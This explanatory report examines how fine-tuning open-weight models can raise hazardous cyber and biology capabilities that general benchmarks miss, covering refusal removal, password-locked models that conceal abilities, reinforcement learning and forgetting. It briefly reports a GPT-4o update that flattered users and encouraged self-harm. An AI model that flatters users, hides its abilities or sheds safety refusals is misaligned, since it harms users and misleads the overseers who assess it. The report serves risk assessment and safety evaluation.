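# Narrow fine-tuning of open-weight AI models: how it can raise dangerous capabilities that general benchmarks miss

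## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and what benchmarks are for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People usually change one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, and a law firm on its own contracts. Fine-tuning can also strengthen hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, for instance with biological agents or cyberattacks. A small amount of training on one subject can make a model much better at that subject while its scores on general tests barely change. Regulators, companies and researchers rely on test scores to judge whether a release is safe, so they need to know what those scores measure and which version of the model was tested.

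### Weights, and what changes when they are public

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the network's output is wrong, over an enormous number of examples. Anyone with the finished weights and the right hardware can run the model. The leading open-weight model in late 2026 is *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, although running the model takes far more hardware than a home computer has.

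The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers. It can therefore check who its users are, screen requests and answers with separate filtering programs, watch for misuse and ban people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these controls after an open release. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Nobody can monitor use centrally, because requests no longer pass through one company's servers.

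Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the company stopped distributing the file, existing copies would still work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, also concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that release permanently ends these options.

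The same page gives reasons to release weights anyway. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data to a provider, and can rely on a version that no provider will alter or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding which models a developer should release.

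A model with open weights is also not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An outsider who wants to know whether a model was trained on a hazardous subject usually has to infer this from the model's answers.

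### Three kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns from them by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces what is called a base model, and most of the model's knowledge seems to come from this stage.

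Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, each typically pairing a request with a good answer. This adjusts the weights so that the model's answers become more like the good ones.

In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. People can rate the attempts, or an automatic check can score them where one exists, for example by testing whether a sum is right or a program runs. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model at tasks for which nobody has written good solutions, as long as a person or an automatic check can recognise one.

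Both stages after pretraining can cost far less than pretraining itself. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model's output. Someone who could never afford pretraining can download a pretrained model and train it further.

They can also be very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as its earlier model, Kimi K3, with substantially more computation spent on training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. The score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, and Moonshot reports gains in every area. General tests are well suited to detecting broad improvement from broad training like this, but less suited to detecting a narrow gain, meaning an improvement confined to one subject or kind of task.

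Developers use fine-tuning to train models to refuse certain requests, as well as to improve their skills. Whether a model refuses a task is little evidence of whether it can do it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI tested two models on cyberattack and biology tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. If SaferAI had marked each refusal as a failure, Opus 4.7 would have looked incompetent at cyberattack tasks, even though it was the stronger model at them. Refusal training also offers little protection in open-weight models, since AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.

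### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right under stated conditions, and those conditions affect it a good deal. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks and let it process at most 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. With one attempt or a lower token limit, the same model would probably have scored lower.

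No one test covers everything, so analysts average several into one score. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, did this with four tests per period. To stop an easy test from counting for more than a hard one, it first set the best result on each test to 100 and scaled the others to match. If the best model got 80% of the answers right and another got 60%, the second received 75. It then averaged the four scores. For the earliest period this gave 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39.9 for Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The method is reasonable, but the average hides how a model did on each test. A model that scores 75 on all four tests gets the same average as one that scores 100 on two and 50 on the other two.

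A general benchmark is a standard test, or an average of tests, meant to measure broad ability. A typical example is MMLU-Pro, a long multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A domain evaluation tests ability in one hazardous field, or in a harmless stand-in for it. AISI's 70 cyber tasks, for example, range from 18 that suit a technically minded beginner to 8 that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a harmless example. The test uses 60 photographs from three builds to measure how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture, and scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

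The two kinds of test can rank the same models quite differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested seven models on MMLU-Pro and two cyber benchmarks: CVE-Bench, which covers known flaws in web software, and Cybench, a set of security-competition puzzles.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (general) | CVE-Bench (cyber) | Cybench (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
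| OpenAI GPT-5 | 89.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 85.5 | 42.2 | 49.5 |

The seven models' scores span fewer than five points on the general exam, 40 on CVE-Bench and almost 57 on Cybench. The lowest scorer on the general exam, gpt-oss, comes second on Cybench. At least among strong models, then, a general score is a poor predictor of a score in a specific domain. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The seven are different models from different companies, so their scores do not show what fine-tuning does to any one of them.

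### How close open models stood to the frontier in late 2026

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so strengthening them matters more than it would if they were years behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a general index built for comparing models over time. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had first reached 337 points only 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag behind the best existing systems could be longer.

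Other general measures roughly agree. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. A single model's score on that index is less certain. Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, which is wider than the eight-point gap.

The lag has tended to be longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. General and cyber tests can give very different pictures of the same model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported its results in a simulated attack on a company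 network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. Its successor has since narrowed the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June 2026 on three newer simulated networks.

How far open models lag depends on the test, even among tests of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data. A figure such as "three months behind" is therefore best read as the lag on one index.

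### One release, many models

All of these measurements describe models as their developers released them. That is nearly sufficient for a closed model, because the developer controls every version the public can use. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can modify it to produce a derivative model, and people have already published thousands of these on hosting sites. The developer's test results apply only to the weights the developer tested. For a derivative model, they are a guess that is good for some abilities and poor for others.

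For example, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points to an unusual passage in the launch post for Moonshot's latest release. The company explains how it measured the model's ability to write working software exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. That is more care than most developers report, but the measurement covers only the model as shipped, not how much of the ability someone could restore. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of modified versions. The only exception they knew of was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI tested versions it had fine-tuned toward hazardous capabilities before release.

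Outside evaluators also mostly test the released version. AISI says its July figures probably slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. It did not set out to measure what further training would add.

A harmless example with invented numbers shows why the omission matters. An accountant downloads an open-weight model that scores 80% on a broad academic exam and 45% on a professional exam in Portuguese tax law. She fine-tunes it on the Portuguese tax code, rulings and worked returns. It now scores 85% on the tax exam and still scores 80% on the broad exam. Someone who compared the two versions only on the broad exam would see no difference, though only the fine-tuned one could do much of a tax adviser's paperwork. If the field were hazardous, an assessor would need to know how large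 such a gain can be and what kind of test would reveal it.

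## Three different things a higher score can mean

When the accountant's model went from 45% to 85% on the tax exam, it may have learned Portuguese tax law from the new material. Or it may have already learned most of that law in pretraining and needed only a little practice to use it reliably. In a hazardous field, a model can also score badly because it refuses the questions. So a higher domain score can mean that the model has stopped refusing, that it now shows an ability it already had, or that it has learned something new. The score can also rise with no change in the weights if someone gives the model a tool such as web search.

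The reason for a higher score matters to an assessor because it affects who could produce the same rise. If refusals were hiding the ability, the developer released it along with the weights, and almost anyone can access it. A new ability depends on the data, money and skill of whoever did the training.

### When the model stops refusing

Training against refusals changes whether a model attempts a task, but not necessarily how well it performs. The effect on its score can still be very large. OpenAI's gpt-oss, as released, scored 0 on one biology test because it refused to answer (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

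If a model mostly declined the tasks before fine-tuning and mostly attempts them afterwards, at least some of the rise in its score probably comes from lost refusals. A better test is to train a second version only to stop refusing and compare the two versions' scores. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks, so any later gain on those tasks would have to come from something other than lost refusals.

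Reducing refusals usually takes the least work of these changes, since refusal training is often easy to reverse in an open-weight model. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Meta model on harmless examples of following instructions. Afterwards, between 34.5% and 39.5% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions and on school mathematics also weakened refusals. A hospital's fine-tuned model could therefore score higher on a hazardous biology test partly because the training added medical knowledge and partly because it weakened refusals, without anyone intending either effect on that test.

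### When the model shows an ability it already had

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French–English dictionary.

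To study the gap between the two, researchers trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems also recovered performance on other groups. The method worked less well when the examples were often wrong, which could be a problem in fields where the model is better than the people writing the examples. An ability that researchers have hidden behind a password may also be easier to recover than one that was unreliable to begin with.

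Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how much information it takes to bring out an ability. They looked for the shortest program that could reach a given score with access to a model's weights. The program could contain training examples, small changes to the weights, or just a prompt. On a test of grade-school mathematics, none of their three pretrained models scored above 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. That is too little data to teach much arithmetic, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights. The last few points took much longer programs. The smallest model needed one of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same test.

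An assessor can look for a hidden ability by giving the original model many attempts at each task. If the model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but over 64 tries it has a 96% chance of at least one success. If the original model can solve in 64 tries what the fine-tuned one solves in one, then fine-tuning has mainly made a rare success common. This check fails on multiple-choice tests, where 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right answer.

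### The "wrapper" hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that nearly all fine-tuning is of this kind. On their account, fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Instead, it adds a thin layer of processing on top of them, which they call a wrapper, that makes the abilities look different from outside.

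The researchers ran their main experiments on very small networks so that they could see what changed inside. In one, they pretrained a network mostly to count how often the letter a appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some runs, they made every fine-tuning string contain exactly one more b than a. A network could then answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. The fine-tuned networks seemed to do something like this. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons (the network's calculating units), a network could count a's again and got worse at counting b's.

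They also tried a more realistic case, with models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning models not to write plot twists, they trained them to write twists again. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories at the start of the retraining and in 56% after 30 steps. A comparison model, which had never seen a twist in pretraining, also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps. The earlier fine-tuning had evidently not removed the first model's ability to write twists. After 3,000 steps, though, the comparison model had learned the ability from the new training and put twists in 81% of its stories, slightly more than the first model.

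If the hypothesis holds for large models, refusal training is also a wrapper, which would explain why people can remove it so easily. Most gains from narrow fine-tuning would then come from abilities the model already had. But the researchers studied tiny models, and mostly fine-tuning that changes the weights in small steps. In some runs with larger steps, the underlying computation did change.

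Later work on reinforcement learning gave the hypothesis a good deal of support. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a large model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the researchers read the original model's working on 25 hard problems it had occasionally solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

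Two papers from 2026 found the same pattern on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

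Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one, the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which makes it about 22 times as common as the wrong one. On a test with one attempt per question, this would look like a sudden new ability. But if the original model has zero probability of giving the right answer, that probability stays at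 zero after training.

### When the model learns something new

Other training does extend what a model can do, most clearly when the training material contains what the model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could give the model new ways of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on facts that were missing from pretraining can in principle add new knowledge.

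Reinforcement learning can also teach new combinations of old skills. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who directed the film. Each version of the model tried 100 such questions, with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 77 of them at least once, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to copy expert examples on the same 200 training questions solved 73. The four-question difference between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning is small, but the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

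*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search system, which scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. The starting model might still have caught up with more attempts, since the original models in the mathematics experiments sometimes needed far more than sixteen to do so.

Results on simpler puzzles are mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to combine given numbers into a target number, and the models then solved problems whose solutions had a structure absent from training. *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. Training raised one model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but models trained on two skills separately improved much less on problems that needed both.

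Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that both sides of this dispute are right about different starting points. If a model already solves a task occasionally, training makes it do so more often. If it has every component skill but never combines them, training may teach it to. If it lacks a component skill, it has to learn that first, usually from worked examples or further pretraining. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some had mastered every step of a task but still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never reached a complete solution that could earn a reward. They began to learn after training on a modest number of examples that combined the steps.

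The amount of training needed to teach something new therefore varies far more than the amount needed to remove refusals. Zhai and colleagues needed only 200 training questions to teach a new combination, whereas teaching a missing body of knowledge can take a great deal of data. It is also harder to show that an ability is new. An assessor has to show that the original model fails over many attempts and with good examples in the prompt, and even then cannot rule out that it would have succeeded with a few hundred more attempts.

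On this evidence, the wrapper hypothesis works well for refusals and for short training on tasks that a model can nearly do. It is less reliable for long tasks in which the model uses tools and each step depends on the last. Many cyberattack tasks are like this, so it would be unwise to assume that fine-tuning a model on them can only bring out abilities it already has.

### What tools add

A model with web search can look up a fact that is nowhere in its weights. Other software can also give the model information it lacks, such as a program that runs its code and returns the errors. These tools don't change the weights, so evaluators can measure a tool's effect by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to reveal its abilities does not measure what tools would add, so evaluators have to test that separately.

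Connecting a model to an existing search tool requires no training and is often cheap, though long searches make each answer more expensive. Training the model to use the tool well costs more and makes the result harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues found that their trained model had improved mainly at using search results, and much less at choosing what to search for. Part of the gain was therefore in the weights, even though the information came from the tool.

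### Dividing up one rise in score

In an invented example, a released model scores 5 out of 100 on an evaluation in a hazardous field, then 60 after someone fine-tunes it and gives it web search. To separate the sources of the increase, an assessor also tests two versions in between.

| Version | Score | Gain over the row above | What can explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 5 | – | – |
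| Trained only to stop refusing | 40 | 35 | Lost refusals |
| The same version with web search | 50 | 10 | The tool |
| Fully fine-tuned, with web search | 60 | 10 | New skill or better elicitation |

Only the last 10 points of the 55-point rise can reflect new skill, so someone who saw only the first and last scores could overestimate how much dangerous knowledge fine-tuning had taught the model. Even those 10 points may come partly or entirely from better elicitation. To find out, the assessor could give the version that scored 50 many attempts at the questions that only the final version got right. If it sometimes succeeds, it probably had the ability already.

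The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps. If the assessor had added search to the released model first, the score might have stayed at 5, because search results don't help if the model refuses the question. The 10 points for search measure what it adds to a model that already answers. A small gain from the last step also doesn't mean the release is safe. The version that scored 50 needed only cheap changes, so 50 is a much better estimate than 5 of what people can do with the released weights.

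### How harmless training can raise hazardous skill

None of this requires training on hazardous material. A chemist planning a safe reaction and one planning a dangerous reaction use much of the same knowledge, and finding a software flaw takes the same skills whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Wallace and colleagues therefore count ordinary training in science or computer security among the ways a model's hazardous capabilities could grow. In one experiment, fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless chemistry closed about 40% of the gap between it and a stronger model on hazardous chemistry tasks (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026).

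Broad training can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) guesses instead that Anthropic had, for the first time, seriously trained a model on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning. Its author had no inside information and Anthropic is better placed to know, but the test scores alone are consistent with either explanation.

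Some developers train for the skill directly. Z.ai had its GLM-5.3 model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the model then scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of two leading American models. Because a model can score highly with or without such direct training, what someone says they trained a derivative model on is weak evidence about its hazardous capabilities. A model fine-tuned to help chemistry students may need the same tests as one fine-tuned for something more alarming.

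## Why training on one subject can leave other abilities almost unchanged

The accountant's model scored 80% on the broad exam both before and after she trained it on Portuguese tax law. This is surprising because a neural network doesn't store its knowledge of tax separately. Many of the weights that help it answer tax questions also help it answer questions about poetry or plumbing, so changing them for one subject could easily damage its performance on others.

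Training a model on one subject sometimes damages its other abilities, but the damage varies enormously, and in some experiments it is close to nothing. Researchers have written about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989, and developers still guard against it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, by mixing some of its earlier training data into the new material to preserve its general abilities. The amount of damage depends heavily on the direction in which training moves the weights, and on how different the new answers are from those the model would have given anyway.

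### Steep and flat directions

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when a model's answers are bad and small when they are good. Each collection of examples has its own loss. Let θ stand for all the weights of the original model and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If the change is small, the loss on general material is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

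Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the starting point, and H is the Hessian, a table of how that slope changes as the weights move. Long pretraining has already lowered the general loss, so the slope is close to zero and the middle term nearly vanishes. The remaining term is half the squared length of the move times the curvature of the loss in that direction. The original model sits at the bottom of something like a long, narrow valley, where a step along the floor barely changes the general loss but a step of the same length up the steep side raises it sharply.

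A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how fine-tuning can change the loss on one subject much more than the general loss. Let the general loss be ½(100a² + 0.01b²) and the narrow loss, on the one subject, be ½(b − 3)². Both weights start at 0, so the general loss is 0 and the narrow loss is 4.5. Fine-tuning on the narrow subject moves b to 3 and leaves a at 0, because a has no effect on the narrow loss. The narrow loss falls to 0, and the general loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045, a hundredth as much. If the narrow loss had depended on a instead, moving a by 3 would have added 450 to the general loss. Moving a by just 0.1 would add 0.5, about eleven times the increase from moving b to 3.

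The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to estimate the Hessian. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated the curvature for a language model with 7 billion weights, averaged over a large sample of text. They then deleted the flattest directions from three of its layers and tested the resulting model.

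| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Deleting the directions that are flat on average left reasoning almost intact but removed nearly all memorised text. Accuracy held up well on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Specialised knowledge therefore seems to rely heavily on these directions, which would explain how a model could gain some of it without losing its ability to reason. This evidence is only indirect, since deleting directions is not the same as fine-tuning. A direction that is flat on average can still be steep for a few examples, so training on tax law might damage a model's memory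 of some obscure Portuguese rivers without visibly changing its average score.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the formula more directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned small language models on program code and compared the rise in general loss with the formula's prediction. The error grew when fine-tuning took larger steps. Because the formula usually predicted too large a rise, it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

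The same researchers also pretrained some models with a method that favours flat regions. Among models that had learned the code equally well, general loss rose by about 0.1 in the flatter model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. In a larger model with about a billion weights, the flatter version lost 31% less than the ordinary one on general benchmarks after training on mathematics. Because the flatter models forgot less after learning the same material, curvature probably causes some of the forgetting. Ordinary models also became steeper in the fine-tuning direction the longer they were pretrained, so a heavily pretrained model may be more fragile than one would expect from its high scores.

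### Low-rank adaptation

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the changes that training can make. The weights in one part of a network form a grid of numbers, W. LoRA freezes this grid and trains two much thinner grids, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the grid's total. Their product can still alter every number in W, but only through combinations of 16 patterns, so there are fewer ways that training can disturb other abilities. However, the formula doesn't limit the size of the changes or keep them in flat directions.

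In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They trained Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on code or mathematics. They measured learning with 164 programming problems and a test of school mathematics, and forgetting by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

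After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%, but the fully fine-tuned model scored lower on the general tests, at 54.5% against 61.7%. After training on mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning again beat LoRA on the subject itself, with 29.3% against 20.3% on the school mathematics test, but the general scores were almost the same, at 61.3% and 61.6%. Those pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, so they probably resemble the model's earlier training text much more closely than code does.

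LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the new task equally well, so learning less can't be the whole explanation. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions with answers, a LoRA model of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and still forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but it could forget more with large training steps.

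*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that a model still lost a substantial part of its earlier performance with ordinary LoRA. As the valley picture predicts, penalizing changes in directions where error on the old material rose steeply preserved about four percentage points of that performance, though stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning of the new task.

### How reinforcement learning stays near its starting point

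The penalty in reinforcement learning for moving too far from the original model is a more explicit restraint than LoRA. It is usually the strength β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures how far the model's answers have drifted:

D(π‖π₀) = average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The average is over answers that the model in training produces. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training makes it choose one of them 90% of the time. If the original model chose that answer half the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If it chose that answer only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 3.8. The penalty is therefore much larger when the answer that training favors was originally rare.

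The penalty covers only the requests that appear in training, so any protection it gives to other subjects is indirect, though it can still matter a great deal. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on a model pretrained on video. Without the penalty, the model's performance improved at first and then collapsed, which the researchers on that earlier work attributed to forgetting.

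Yet reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities without such a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same requests. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded. They trained dozens of versions with different settings for each method, then compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old ones. The language model's old tasks included general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions.

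With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the old tasks much more. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp fall in the old scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, whereas the example answers in supervised fine-tuning may be correct but unlike anything the model would have written. To test this, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, while checking whether it still recognised pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as correct for an even number, so the task had many equally good solutions. Supervised training on an arbitrary set of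 correct answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But when the researchers chose the correct answers closest to the network's original behaviour, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In this small network, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned versions on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers swapped the two models' places in the formula above. The figure for the language models was 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved did worse, and even one that weighted each change by its estimated importance to the old task accounted for only 58% in the small network. This limits how much of the forgetting the curvature formula can explain, perhaps because the weights changed too much for an approximation that assumes small changes.

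Another explanation was that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The altered weights were spread through nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated two training runs but allowed only those weights to change, the models did at least as well on the tests as those from the original runs.

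How many weights stayed the same depended mostly on whether the training answers resembled the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged. The KL penalty had almost no effect. With it, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% when both the penalty and a related limit on the size of each update were removed.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the unchanged weights resulted from rounding. The models stored their weights in a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. When the researchers repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. Reinforcement learning had made very small changes to weights throughout the network, and bfloat16 had rounded many of them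 away. The number of altered weights therefore depends more on the size of the changes than on whether the new skill has its own set of weights.

Later work supports the practical finding more firmly than the proposed law. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning but large losses with supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again used a 3-billion-weight model and science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular jobs, but it learned the new task more slowly. According to that paper, KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

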